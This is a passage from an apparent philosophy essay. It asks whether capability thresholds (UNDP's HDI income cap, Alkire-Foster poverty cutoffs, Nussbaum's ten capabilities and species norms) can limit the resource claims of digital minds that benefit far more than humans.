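UNDP uses the logarithm because it expects each extra dollar to expand people's capabilities less than the one before. The logarithm slows the growth of the income index but never stops it. Each doubling of income adds about 0.10, so without a cap the index would keep rising, reaching 2 at about $56 million per person. Going from $74,000 to $75,000 adds 0.0020. The next $1,000 would add almost the same amount without the cap but adds nothing with it, a sudden drop that diminishing returns cannot explain.

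The income cap changes how countries rank. In UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), Norway has an income of $112,710 per person and an HDI of 0.970, just behind first-placed Iceland at 0.972. Removing the income cap alone raises Norway's score to about 0.99 and puts it first. Liechtenstein, with $166,812 per person, rises from 17th place to above Iceland. The other maxima also work as caps. Norwegian children can expect 18.8 years of schooling, but we can reproduce Norway's published score only by counting 18.

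This suggests that the income cap has a sensible purpose, which is to limit how far a surplus in one dimension can hide a shortage in another. A measure meant as an alternative to national income would be less useful if very rich countries could make up for mediocre schooling with ever more money. Qatar has $105,353 per person, but its adults average only 10.8 years of schooling, and it ranks 43rd. UNDP still prints the full incomes in the same table, so capping the scores does not commit it to the view that the $37,710 per person that Norway has above the cap is worthless.

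The caps make no difference for most of the world. In 2023 the average life expectancy was 73.4 years and the average income was $20,327, both well below their maximums, and only nine countries exceeded the income maximum. UNDP uses the index largely to follow progress below the caps. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The caps do little to hinder tracking of that slowdown.

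### A national average and one rich mind

UNDP caps a country's average income, not any individual's income, so the cap does not stop a single super-beneficiary from dominating the HDI. A country of 1,000 inhabitants, each with an income of $10,000, has an income index of 0.70. If a digital mind with an income of $50 million replaces one of the inhabitants, the average rises to $59,990 and the income index to 0.97, although no human is any richer. The cap, which is $75,000, has no effect until the digital mind's income reaches about $65 million.

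UNDP also calculates an inequality-adjusted version of the index, in which the same digital mind lowers the country's income index from 0.70 to 0.16 instead of raising it to 0.97. UNDP measures inequality as 1 − *g*/*m*, where *g* is the geometric mean of the incomes and *m* is the ordinary average, and reduces the income index by that proportion. A single huge income has very little effect on the geometric mean, which is only about $10,090 in the example. The ratio *g*/*m* is therefore about 0.17, and the adjusted income index is 0.97 × 0.17, or 0.16.

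Neither result helps much in settling what the digital mind may claim. The first counts its wealth as though it belonged to everyone, and the second counts it as a loss, even though nobody has lost anything. To limit individual claims, a ceiling has to apply to each individual separately.

### Income and happiness

In earlier editions of its technical notes, UNDP justified the $75,000 cap by citing a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton as evidence that income above that level brings almost no further gain in well-being. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2023/2024 technical notes* (2024) and the 2025 edition omit the citation. Both give only the reason in the table above, which describes what the cap does but does not explain why it is set at $75,000.

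The maximum stayed at $75,000 when its units changed from 2017 dollars in the 2023/2024 notes to 2021 dollars in the 2025 notes. Since a dollar bought less in 2021 than in 2017, the ceiling fell in real terms. The number of countries above it rose from five to nine between the two editions, though some of them may also have become richer.

Kahneman and Deaton had asked people yes-or-no questions about their feelings on the previous day. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, then flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth instead asked people how they felt at that moment and let them answer on a continuous scale. His *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) analysed over a million such reports from a large American sample. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

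Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, as a third party, to find out why they disagreed. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), the three reanalysed the real-time reports and found a plateau only among the least happy 20% of people. They compared people at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 85th percentiles of happiness in each income group, and measured how happiness changed with income separately below and above $100,000. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in the least happy group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. In the middle range it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis, and the three tell readers not to assume that he endorses it.

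Killingsworth and colleagues' explanation for the earlier plateau is especially awkward for the HDI, because UNDP had mistaken a limit in the questionnaire for a limit in human happiness. They write that the 2010 questions could not distinguish between degrees of happiness because of a ceiling effect, which occurs when too many people give the highest possible answer for a test to tell them apart. Someone who was fairly happy yesterday and someone who was overjoyed can both answer "yes". The questions were better at detecting unhappiness, so they could show the point at which more money stopped reducing it.

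None of this shows that happiness rises without limit. These studies compare people with different incomes, so some of the relationship may have causes other than money. The data also cover a limited range of incomes. A Washington Post article listed in NCBI's *Can money buy happiness?* (2023) describes the gains as holding for most Americans earning up to $500,000, far below the resources a super-beneficiary might use. But for most people happiness does not level off at $75,000, and that plateau was supposed to be the evidence for a ceiling.

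Killingsworth found in 2021 that happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, which is the shape UNDP's income index would have without the cap. On that line, going from $75,000 to $150,000 brings as much happiness as going from $37,500 to $75,000. If happiness were the right guide, the logarithm would already account for diminishing returns, and the cap would ignore real gains.

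Even if happiness stopped rising completely above some income, that would be weak evidence that capabilities stop rising there too. In Sen's example, a cheerful disabled man has a claim to help although he is as happy as everyone else, so a capability theorist should not conclude that people have enough income merely because more money would not make them happier. Someone in the least happy 20% might gain no happiness from a second $100,000 but could still use it to leave a bad job or move abroad.

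### Two cutoffs and M0

The MPI is a better model for a ceiling on individuals, because it records what each person lacks instead of averaging achievements over a country. *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) describes its method, which measures poverty in several dimensions at once using two kinds of cutoff. A deprivation cutoff in each dimension determines whether a person is deprived in it. A poverty cutoff then determines how many deprivations a person must have to count as poor. Older methods tended to count people as poor either if they were deprived in any dimension (the union approach) or only if they were deprived in all of them (the intersection approach).

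The MPI's ten indicators include nutrition, years of schooling, drinking water and electricity. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people in 108 countries are poor by this standard, nearly 19% of the population the index covers.

Censoring happens twice. First, the researcher replaces every achievement with a 1 if it is below the deprivation cutoff and a 0 if it is not, so all information about how far above the cutoff someone is disappears. Second, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains, the researcher replaces the entries of anyone who is not poor with zeroes, which removes any deprivations that person does have. The average of all the remaining entries is the main measure, M0. If all dimensions have equal weight, this is the same as

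M0 = headcount ratio × average intensity

The headcount ratio is the share of the population that is poor. The average intensity is the average share of dimensions in which poor people are deprived.

Suppose A and C are humans, B is a digital mind, and their poverty is measured in three equally weighted dimensions. The cutoffs are 10 units of energy a day, 5 hours of learning a week, and 30 days of security, which is the notice an individual gets before others may withdraw what it needs to survive. An individual is poor if it is deprived in at least two dimensions.

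| Individual | Energy (cutoff 10) | Learning (cutoff 5) | Security (cutoff 30) | Deprivations | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 60 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 6 | 90 | 0 | No |
| C | 15 | 8 | 10 | 1 | No |
| B after an enormous gain | 12,000 | 6 | 90 | 0 | No |

A is the only poor individual of the three and is deprived in two of the three dimensions, so M0 is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. B's energy then rises a thousandfold. If B uses it to think faster or feel more pleasure, the gain may be larger than anything A or C could experience. M0 stays at about 0.22, because B's entry for energy is 0 both before and after the increase.

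Under the union approach C counts as poor too, so the headcount ratio is 2/3, the average intensity is 1/2, and M0 is 1/3. B's gain still adds nothing, because B is above every deprivation cutoff no matter how many deprivations it takes to be poor. The method is a counting ceiling because it censors gains above the deprivation cutoffs.

M0 also misses some changes that matter to people who are badly off. If A's energy rises from 4 to 9, M0 stays the same, because A is still below the cutoff. Alkire and Foster's method includes related measures that reflect how far below the cutoff a poor person is, but differences above the cutoff don't affect those measures either. If A's energy reaches 10, A has only one deprivation left and stops counting as poor. M0 then falls to zero, even though A still gets too little learning and C could lose everything at ten days' notice.

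C's position could be common among digital minds. A mind with plenty of energy and learning, whose owner may delete it tomorrow, has only one of the three deprivations. A measure with a poverty cutoff of two would not count the mind as poor, however much that deprivation mattered to it. The researcher could give security a greater weight, or use the union approach, but has to decide this before measuring anything. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* acknowledges that designing a particular measure involves value judgements.

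Copying causes a different problem. If someone makes 97 copies of B, the population rises to 100 and M0 falls from 0.22 to less than 0.01, though A is still just as poor. A government could therefore lower M0 by running more digital minds that aren't poor. Governments could avoid this problem by publishing the number of poor individuals alongside M0, or by measuring humans and digital minds separately.

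### What carries over to digital minds

Once somebody has chosen the cutoffs, the arithmetic of both measures works for any being, so a researcher can cap or censor a digital mind's achievements as easily as a human's. The mind's efficiency makes no difference to its score above the cutoff, but below it efficiency still counts in the mind's favour, as in the earlier energy example, because lifting digital minds out of poverty might well take the fewest resources.

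Choosing the cutoffs is much harder. Suppose human happiness really did stop rising at an income of $75,000. If happiness were what we cared about, this would give us a reason not to count a human's income above that level, but no reason to stop counting for a mind whose happiness keeps rising. Setting each individual's ceiling at the point where it personally stops gaining would not solve the problem, because that rule puts no limit on the claims of a mind that never stops gaining, and the ceiling was supposed to restrain such a mind.

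The rule would have odd results among humans too. Applied to the 2023 findings, it would set a ceiling at about $100,000 for the least happy people and none for the happiest, so cheerful people would be entitled to more money. The happiest people's gains accelerate with the logarithm of income, but this need not mean that each dollar brings more than the last, so they are not quite utility monsters. Still, a capability theorist has no reason to welcome the rule, since Sen developed his approach in opposition to favouring people for their talent for happiness.

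The health index has a similar problem. For an index that compares women with men, UNDP uses a life expectancy range of 22.5 to 87.5 years for women and 17.5 to 82.5 years for men, because it attributes an average advantage of five years to women's biology. A woman's life expectancy of 85 therefore scores the same as a man's of 80. If UNDP treated digital minds the same way, it would give them their own range. With a range of 0 to 1,000 years, a population of digital minds that lasted 500 years on average would get a health index of 0.5 and look worse off than the people of Benin. On the human range, the same population would score 1. The score depends almost entirely on the choice of range, and UNDP would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or years as the mind experiences them.

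Some of the indicators fit digital minds badly at any level. The HDI uses years of schooling as a proxy for knowledge, but a mind that can learn a language in an afternoon may never go to school. Its education index would then be 0, and so would its whole score, because the HDI is a geometric mean. It would rank below every country even though it knew more than their professors. A better measure would test knowledge directly.

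The better reason for a counting ceiling, which does not depend on satiation, is that the measure exists to show who is deprived. Alkire and Foster suggest interpreting M0 as a measure of unfreedom, and B's extra 11,988 units of energy do not reduce A's unfreedom. Similarly, if energy cannot make up for a lack of security, it makes sense to stop an enormous supply of energy from hiding a shortage of security in a single score, whether the score is for a digital mind or for Qatar.

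This defence justifies leaving the surplus out of a poverty statistic, but it does not show that the surplus is worthless or that B has no claim to it. It also sets no limit on how much B may keep, unlike the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's riches line.

If a government gave out processor time solely to reduce M0, however, digital minds above the cutoffs would never receive any. The ceiling on what M0 counts would then also be a ceiling on what those minds could claim, although M0 was meant only to show who lacks energy.

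## Nussbaum's ten capabilities: where each one stops

Alkire and Foster's cutoffs help a researcher decide whom to count as poor. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) instead uses thresholds to define what citizens can demand as a matter of justice. She argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires an ample level of each of the following ten capabilities.

| Capability | What it includes |
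|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a human life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Good health, adequate food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, security against violent assault, sexual and reproductive choice |
| Senses, imagination and thought | An adequate education, free expression, enjoyable experiences, avoiding pain that does no good |
| Emotions | Love, grief, longing, gratitude and justified anger, without overwhelming fear |
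| Practical reason | Forming a conception of the good and planning one's own life |
| Affiliation | Living with and for other people, and having their respect as an equal |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laughing, playing and enjoying recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, and equal rights to property and employment |

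The list is for human beings, and Nussbaum calls it open-ended and expects to revise it (*Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, 2003). Applying it to digital minds is new and raises the question of who sets the level of each capability for them.

Nussbaum sets the same threshold for everyone and rejects the idea that people's entitlements should be proportional to their innate intelligence or skill. People who need more help to reach the threshold should therefore get more. In the super-beneficiary argument, by contrast, whoever benefits most from a resource has the strongest claim to it.

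### Priority without trading

Nussbaum (2014) describes the list as a set of entitlements that all citizens can claim "up to a specified threshold level". We can write the distance that remains as

shortfall = max(0, threshold − level)

which is zero for anyone at or above the threshold. Everybody has ten such shortfalls, and a government may not make up for one by providing a surplus elsewhere. In Nussbaum's example, a citizen whose religious freedom the state has violated has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. Money would not settle the claim. Similarly, a digital mind that thinks brilliantly but has no legal protection against deletion would keep its full claim to protection.

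Two of the capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, also affect what counts as having the others. Nussbaum says that if people are well nourished but have no say over their health and nutrition, society is looking after them as we look after infants. A digital mind that needed only electricity to stay healthy might still lack the full capability for health if it had no say over its own care.

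In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique, Stein (2009) concludes that Nussbaum's theory gives absolute priority to shortfalls below the capability thresholds. On this reading, no benefit to people above the thresholds, however large, could justify withholding an improvement from someone below one. Stein relies mainly on her book *Frontiers of Justice*, in which she rejects policies that benefit a group unless they deliver the central capabilities to every person. Alexander Kaufman had suggested that the priority might be weaker, because she once wrote that governments should choose institutions "at least in part" to promote the thresholds. Stein replies that in context she means only that justice may demand more once everyone has reached them.

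Nussbaum's wording is sometimes weaker. In 2003 she writes that violating a core entitlement is a cost of a distinctive kind, one that no citizen should have to bear, but a distinctive cost need not outweigh every other cost. Still, the absolute reading fits most of what she says, and it would do the most to restrain a super-beneficiary. Suppose a woman cannot read, and a digital mind above all ten thresholds would gain a million times as much as she would from the money for her lessons. On the absolute reading she gets the lessons, and unlike the fixed weight in the pleasure-wizard example, an absolute priority protects her however efficient the mind is.

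Stein also notices that the ban on trading works in only one direction. A government may not push someone below the threshold for emotional health to provide a great deal of employment opportunity above the threshold. But it must give up employment opportunity above the threshold if doing so would bring someone up to the threshold for emotional health. Whatever people have above the thresholds can therefore be used to provide what others lack. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* assesses her claim that every nation currently fails to bring all its citizens to the thresholds. If the claim is true, everyone's surplus can already be transferred in this way, and the thresholds work as holding ceilings.

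Nussbaum's capability thresholds might stop limiting a digital mind's claims if everybody reached them. Nussbaum leaves open how the remaining resources should then be distributed, so a digital mind could claim them on some other ground.

### Natural ends and chosen ones

Some of the capabilities have a built-in limit. A citizen with the same vote as everyone else cannot have more political equality, since a second vote would make the others unequal. Nussbaum thinks that only equality is adequate for voting and religious freedom, and that giving women half as many votes as men would be plainly disrespectful even if half were enough. This limit does not depend on human bodies or lifespans, so a digital mind could accept it for the same reason as a human.

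Security against assault also has a natural limit, reached when nobody attacks you or, if you are a digital mind, tampers with your memory. Freedom from humiliation and freedom from pointless pain have similar limits. A mind's speed or capacity for happiness doesn't change these limits. But it may be impossible to say when a government has spent enough on these goals, because another guard or security audit can nearly always reduce the risk of an attack a little further.

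Length of life and health have no ceiling unless someone sets one. A woman of eighty can benefit from another ten years as she did from the last ten, and a digital mind could always benefit from one more backup. Nussbaum says that a being that was neither mortal nor vulnerable could not have human dignity, just as a diamond could not have the beauty of a cherry tree in bloom. This may explain why a dignified human life includes growing old, but it gives no reason to limit the claims of a mind that does not age. Someone also has to set the ceiling for material conditions. Nussbaum suggests that decent, ample housing may be enough even if some people have better housing, which leaves a nation to decide what is ample.

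Thought, emotion, affiliation, practical reason, play and concern for other species have no evident limit. Nussbaum says an adequate education includes, but is not limited to, literacy and basic mathematical and scientific training. Nobody runs out of things to learn. She defends play partly by pointing to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework. These women clearly have too little leisure, but their example does not show the most leisure that anyone could use.

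Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have several of these goods to a superhuman degree. A superintelligent machine could develop intellectual virtues beyond the human range. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, a designer could combine these efficiently enough for a digital mind to keep up more and deeper friendships than a human can, for far longer. For achievement, they draw on the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, who hold that the best achievements reach difficult goals through plans that divide into increasingly detailed sub-plans. A mind whose attention and motivation never flagged could carry out far more elaborate plans than any human.

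All this is compatible with a threshold. Shulman and Bostrom discuss how well a life can go, whereas Nussbaum deliberately avoids a complete account of what makes life good and asks which opportunities a society must secure. She could agree that a mind with ten thousand close friends has more friendship than any human, and add that it had enough opportunity for friendship well before it had that many friends. The further friendships would be real goods, but the mind would have no claim under her list to the computing power they require.

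It is harder to explain why "enough" should come so early for a mind with such large powers. Nussbaum says that the capability approach draws on an intuitive idea of waste and starvation, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that a lack of education leaves people "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their nature. A digital mind capable of superhuman mathematics might say the same if it got only enough computing time for school algebra. Nussbaum does not think that every innate power deserves support, but her example of an unimportant one is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, and mathematics is more important than that.

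A better reply is that Nussbaum doesn't match entitlements to talent. A human prodigy has a claim to a good education, but not to everything that would develop her gift. If this is fair to the prodigy, it seems fair to the digital mind too. The mind could object that the prodigy can still use most of her powers, while it would be using almost none of its own. I don't think the comparison fully answers that objection.

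### Eighty years in 29 days

Suppose that a normal human life lasts 80 years and that a digital mind runs 1,000 times faster than a human. The time it takes to experience 80 years is

80 × 365.25 / 1,000 ≈ 29.2 days

This mind has had a full human lifespan within a month of starting up if we measure by subjective time, as Shulman and Bostrom prefer. If the threshold for life is also a ceiling, this capability gives it no claim to a second month. If we measure by calendar time, it could claim another 79 years and 11 months, in which it would experience nearly 80,000 more years.

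In the earlier energy illustration, a human needs 12 units a year, or 960 over an 80-year life. A digital mind gets ten years of experience from one unit, so it needs 8 units for 80 subjective years. Running it at full speed for 80 calendar years takes 8,000 units, about as much as eight humans need over their lifetimes.

Subjective time is a fairer measure than calendar time of how much life each mind has had, although calendar time looks more generous. The government could meet the calendar requirement with 8 units by running the mind at human speed. It could also run the mind at full speed for 86 seconds a day and leave it off the rest of the time. Either way, the mind would take 80 calendar years to have the same 80 years of experience that it could have had in a month. A mind that runs at a tenth of human speed would have only 8 years of experience in that time.

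Other capabilities depend on calendar time. If the fast mind asks a human friend a question and the friend takes a minute to answer, the mind waits almost 17 subjective hours. Elections held every four years are 4,000 subjective years apart for it, so if its support ends after 29 days, or about 80 subjective years, it will probably never vote. A government that ended support at that point could therefore leave the mind without enough political participation or human company. A right to slow down would help, because at human speed the same 8 units would last the mind through 20 elections.

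Even by subjective time, the mind still has a claim to continued life after 29 days. An 81-year-old woman with pneumonia has had a life of normal length, but we would still think she has a claim to antibiotics. Nussbaum lists health and security against assault separately from a life of normal length, and neither has an age limit. If we read the list in the same way for a digital mind, its owner may not delete it on day 30, just as a nurse may not smother the woman because she has turned 81.

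A ceiling on length of life would at most remove a digital mind's claim that other people should pay to extend its life. Even this is doubtful, because electricity and repairs are roughly equivalent to a human's food and medicine, which belong under health. The ceiling would then save nothing unless the government also set a ceiling on health.

The phrase "normal length" raises a different problem for minds with short lives. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies may often delete obsolete minds and replace them with more productive ones, so that large numbers of mature minds die young even though they could have lived long. If "normal" meant "usual", a mind in an industry that deletes its products after a week would have no claim to a second week. Shulman and Bostrom suggest instead that dying young while others live long could give such minds an especially strong claim to more time. This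 fits better with Nussbaum's mention of not dying prematurely. If these minds run at human speed, a threshold of 80 subjective years supports their claim instead of limiting it.

### Insatiable entitlements

A ceiling limits only claims to gains above it. On the absolute reading, anyone below a threshold has priority over everything that others have above theirs. Stein argues that some people will always be below, because no amount of resources could give them a normal lifespan or good health. But one more doctor, hospital or research project could nearly always bring them slightly closer to the threshold, or slightly raise their chance of a large improvement. Stein calls their claims to these resources insatiable entitlements.

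Insatiable entitlements go beyond ordinary diminishing returns. The second million dollars that a government spends on reducing infant mortality may save fewer lives than the first and still be well spent, but an insatiable entitlement requires the government to keep spending long after the money has stopped doing much good. Stein quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that medical procedures that keep people barely alive could cost enough to reduce everyone else to poverty. He also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who imagines a society with only one member below the minimum. That society would apparently have to devote all its resources to that person before it spent anything on improving the lives of the rest, which Singer calls an absurdity.

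A digital mind could have such a claim too. Imagine a vast, badly damaged mind that needs a whole data centre to follow a conversation. With *r* units of resource, its level of functioning is

level = 100*r* / (*r* + 10)

and the threshold is 100. The mind reaches a level of 90 with 90 units, 99 with 990 units and 99.9 with 9,990 units, but it never reaches 100. As long as it is the only individual below a threshold, the absolute rule assigns it every unit that anyone else has to spare. This mind is the reverse of a super-beneficiary, because its claim is so large only because it gets so little from each unit.

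A mind in extreme pain could also have an enormous claim. Nussbaum's list includes being able to avoid pain that does no good, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds may be capable of misery well outside human experience. If such a mind ran 1,000 times faster than a human, it would experience more than two and a half years of suffering in one day of neglect. No ceiling would limit its claim to relief, and there seems to be no good reason to want one.

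The theory may give this mind too little. If a human has slightly too little schooling while the mind is in agony, both are below a threshold, and according to Stein the theory has no principle for choosing between them. He illustrates the gap with four patients. Without treatment, the first would die 40 years short of a normal lifespan, and treatment would give her 20 of those years. The second would die 50 years short and could gain 5. The other two would each die 2 years short, and both could reach the full span. We can help only the first, only the second, or the last two together. The first choice gains the most years, the second helps whoever is worst off, and the third brings the most people to the threshold. *Frontiers of Justice* leaves such choices open and calls what to do next a purely practical question. Stein replies that who should receive a scarce organ is obviously a question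 of justice.

Stein also thinks that Nussbaum tacitly compares how much good different uses of money would do. She supports expensive individual help for disabled children in rich countries but recommends primary schooling for all in poor countries, and he sees no other explanation for the difference. If we extended that principle to digital minds, the most efficient ones below the threshold would have priority, as in the earlier energy example.

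Nussbaum's 2011 book gives part of an answer. She writes that one option can be clearly better than another even when both wrong somebody, and that governments should move people closer to a threshold even when they cannot yet bring them all the way to it. She also accepts that it can be a reason to prioritise a functioning that it is "fertile", Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's term for one that tends to promote other capabilities. Relieving agony would often pass this test, because someone in agony can do little else. But this is the wrong reason to relieve it, since the test would favour a mind that could go on to work and make friends over one that could only stop suffering.

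### Prevention, cost and weaker priority

Society can avoid some of these claims by not creating the minds that would have them. Nussbaum treats a tragic choice as a reason to look for ways to prevent such choices in future. Poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and nearly eliminated illiteracy. Similarly, a government could forbid companies to build a mind unless they showed that it could reach the thresholds at a reasonable cost. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, so they would include measures against such lives in any compromise, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

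If a mind already exists and is in pain, it is too late to prevent that pain. Its owner could end the pain at almost no cost by pausing the mind, but a paused mind has none of the other capabilities. Rewriting the mind so that it no longer suffered would be better, provided that it agreed and remained the same mind.

A government could instead lower a threshold when reaching it would take too many resources. Nussbaum already wants thresholds that are "aspirational but not utopian". Stein objects that a single level for everybody would have to be ridiculously low to end insatiable claims. The alternative is to lower the level only for individuals who need a lot of resources to reach it. For the damaged mind, each further unit adds about 1,000/(*r* + 10)² to its level. If the government stops providing units when the next one would add less than 0.1, the mind gets 90 units and its threshold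 falls from 100 to 90.

Stein would welcome this as a roundabout way of using the utilitarian principle to limit claims. It also restores a small advantage to efficient converters. A second mind that needs only a hundredth as much of the resource to reach a given level would get 9.9 units under the same rule, and its threshold would be 99. It could claim a higher level than the damaged mind, or than a human who needed as much of the resource as the damaged mind, while using about a ninth as much as either. But it could never claim a level above 100, so even a super-beneficiary could not take everything.

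Nussbaum has considered and rejected lower thresholds for particular individuals, at least for disabled people. In passages that Stein quotes, she discusses Sesha, who has a severe intellectual disability and cannot reach every threshold. She argues that society should keep the same list and level for Sesha as for everyone else, because a lower standard would be an easy way of "getting off the hook". The danger would be greater with digital minds, since a company could reduce what it owed a mind by designing that mind to be expensive to satisfy.

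Another possibility is to limit the resources that any one individual can claim. Under Rawls's theory, as Stein points out, equality never entitles anyone to more than an equal share of income and wealth, so no claim is unlimited. But a limit meant to control the claims of damaged minds would also deny help to anyone who needs more than an equal share to escape death or terrible pain.

Stein recommends weakening the priority, so that a large benefit above the thresholds can outweigh a tiny improvement below them. This is sensible among humans, since hardly anyone would spend a million dollars to give a dying baby one more minute of life if the money could do a great deal of good elsewhere. But with super-beneficiaries around, the absolute priority that Stein finds so implausible protects humans. Weakening it would be dangerous, because a sufficiently efficient digital mind could overcome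 any fixed weight on gains below the threshold.

A government might try to keep the protection and still limit the resources it requires by comparing the damaged mind's needs only with those of others below a threshold. But if the damaged mind were the last one below a threshold, there would be no other needs to compare with its own, and it could again claim everything that everyone else had to spare. To avoid this, the government has to give some weight to benefits above the thresholds without letting a super-beneficiary's benefits outweigh everything else. It could count those benefits only up to a second, higher ceiling, but it would then have to justify that ceiling too.

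## The species norm: whose form of life sets the level

Nussbaum wrote her list of capabilities for human beings, then extended it to other animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023). She sets each creature's level by the characteristic form of life of its kind, which she calls the species norm. Animals therefore don't get the human levels, since a rabbit, for example, has no use for a vote. If we extend this idea to digital minds, we have to decide whether a mind with far greater powers than ours should have the human level or a level of its own.

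### The chimpanzee and the child

Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, explains the norm by comparing a chimpanzee with a child who has a mental disability. Some of their abilities may be similar, but the child's disability cuts her off from friendships, family life and political participation that she could otherwise have had, while the chimpanzee gets on well in its own community. Nussbaum concludes that society should make a big effort to give a child with Down syndrome the fullest benefits of citizenship, because she can flourish only as a human being. Expensive attempts to teach a chimpanzee language may interest scientists, but they are not a matter of basic justice. The College of Charleston's course notes on her work, *Martha Nussbaum*, add that the point holds even if the chimpanzee and the human have the same capacities, so what we owe an individual depends on its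 kind as well as on what it can do.

The philosopher James Rachels held the opposite view, that only an individual's own capacities matter, not its species. Nussbaum agrees with him that a creature's complexity affects what can harm it, so it makes no sense to complain that a worm lacks autonomy. She also agrees that forms of life have no natural ranking.

The norm depends on value judgments as well as on how a species behaves. Nussbaum leaves the human capacity for cruelty off the list because she includes only powers she judges to be good. Tigers are a harder case, since a tiger that cannot hunt may suffer from frustration. She sees no value in the killing itself, but thinks there may be value in using the predatory instinct. The Bronx Zoo found that it could satisfy a tiger with a large ball on a rope, heavy enough to resist as a gazelle would.

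According to the 2023 book, as quoted in Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts*, every sentient creature should have the opportunity to flourish "in the form of life characteristic for that creature". The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* gives the examples of pigs, which wallow and root, and dolphins, which swim long distances and play. Both need health and mobility, but a dolphin needs far more space to move. Levels set this way can require vastly different amounts of resources, and few people would think it unfair to the pig that the dolphin gets more room.

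Nussbaum makes sentience a minimum condition for moral status, so a digital mind would have to be able to feel before her theory could give it any entitlements. A mind with powerful preferences but no feelings would have no entitlements, although it might be a super-beneficiary on some preference theories of well-being. For a digital mind that does feel, the theory needs a norm, and Nussbaum developed hers for creatures whose forms of life had evolved before anyone asked what we owe them.

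### A chimpanzee's ceiling for humans

Applying human capability levels to everyone would restrain a super-beneficiary's claims very effectively. In the earlier example, a human, A, needed 2 units of a resource for each unit of functioning, and a digital mind, B, needed 1. With a ceiling of 20 for both, B had no claim to more than 20 of the 100 units, even if it had a million times A's powers.

But suppose chimpanzees had set the level for everyone. They might reasonably have included food, health, room to move, company and play, and left out language and schooling. A woman who had everything on their list but could not speak or read would have reached the ceiling. If she asked for reading lessons, the chimpanzees could point out that they live well without books. She would think they were wrong to assume that what is enough for a chimpanzee is enough for everyone. A mind much larger than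 ours could make the same complaint about a human ceiling.

One reply is that humans have crossed a line that chimpanzees have not. We can plan a life, argue about justice and make laws, whereas a larger mind would only do the same things better. This is plausible for some capabilities, since a being that can understand an election has what it needs to vote in one. Theories that fix the level by equal standing or by the moral powers of a citizen develop the idea further. The reply is much less plausible for knowledge or length of life, which have no obvious line at the human level. We would also struggle to notice a line above us, just as a chimpanzee presumably has no idea what it is missing by not reading.

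Shulman and Bostrom have a similar suspicion about the idea that human-sized minds produce welfare most efficiently. To see what that idea requires, let *s* be a mind's size relative to a human's, and suppose that its cost is proportional to *s* and its welfare to *s^p*. Then

welfare per unit of cost = *s^p* / *s* = *s*^(*p* − 1)

If *p* is less than 1, welfare per unit of cost falls as minds get larger, which favours tiny minds. If *p* is greater than 1, it rises, which favours giant ones. Human-sized minds produce the most welfare per unit of cost only if *p* is above 1 for minds smaller than ours and below 1 for larger minds. With values of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, a mind a quarter of our size and a mind four times our size would both produce half as much welfare per unit of cost as we do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an unlikely coincidence for *p* to change at exactly our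 size.

They add that even if the peak were at human size, the human brain might not be the best design of that size. Much of our cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people can be just as aware as people with excellent eyesight, and have the same moral status. An engineer who wanted only awareness could presumably leave that tissue out.

Their argument concerns efficiency, but a ceiling requires the stronger claim that welfare stops growing at human size. A human-sized mind could be the most efficient even if larger minds had much more total welfare. In the example, a mind four times our size has twice our welfare. For welfare to stop growing at human size, *p* would have to drop to zero there, which would be an even stranger coincidence. Anyone who says that a digital mind cannot really benefit beyond the human level has to defend this stronger claim.

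A defender of a claim ceiling can accept that the further benefits are real and deny only that anyone owes them to the mind. The level is then a moral decision, which still needs a reason but does not require the growth of welfare to change abruptly at that point. Stein notes that Nussbaum lets thresholds vary somewhat between societies but insists that a nation fails its citizens if it provides free education only up to the age of twelve. This is a sensible way to set a minimum for people, but it does not explain why the schooling that suits a twelve-year-old, or even a professor, should be the most that a much larger mind can claim.

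### A level for each kind

Setting the level by each mind's own kind avoids the complaint about the chimpanzees and fits better with Nussbaum's reasons for extending the list to animals. In *Working with and for Animals*, Nussbaum (2018) objects to theories that rank forms of life by their likeness to human life, because they don't capture how varied and complex animal lives are. If likeness to humans is a bad standard for animals, it is probably a bad one for digital minds too.

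The difficulty is that the level now rises with the mind's powers. Suppose the human level is still 20, there are 100 units to share, and B's norm is a multiple of the human one. The table shows how many units A gets under three rules, none of which counts anything above an individual's own norm.

| B's norm, as a multiple of A's | Units B needs to reach its norm | A's units, if the planner seeks the greatest total functioning | A's units, if both get the same fraction of their norm | A's units, if both get equal functioning until one reaches its norm |
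|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 28.6 | 40 |
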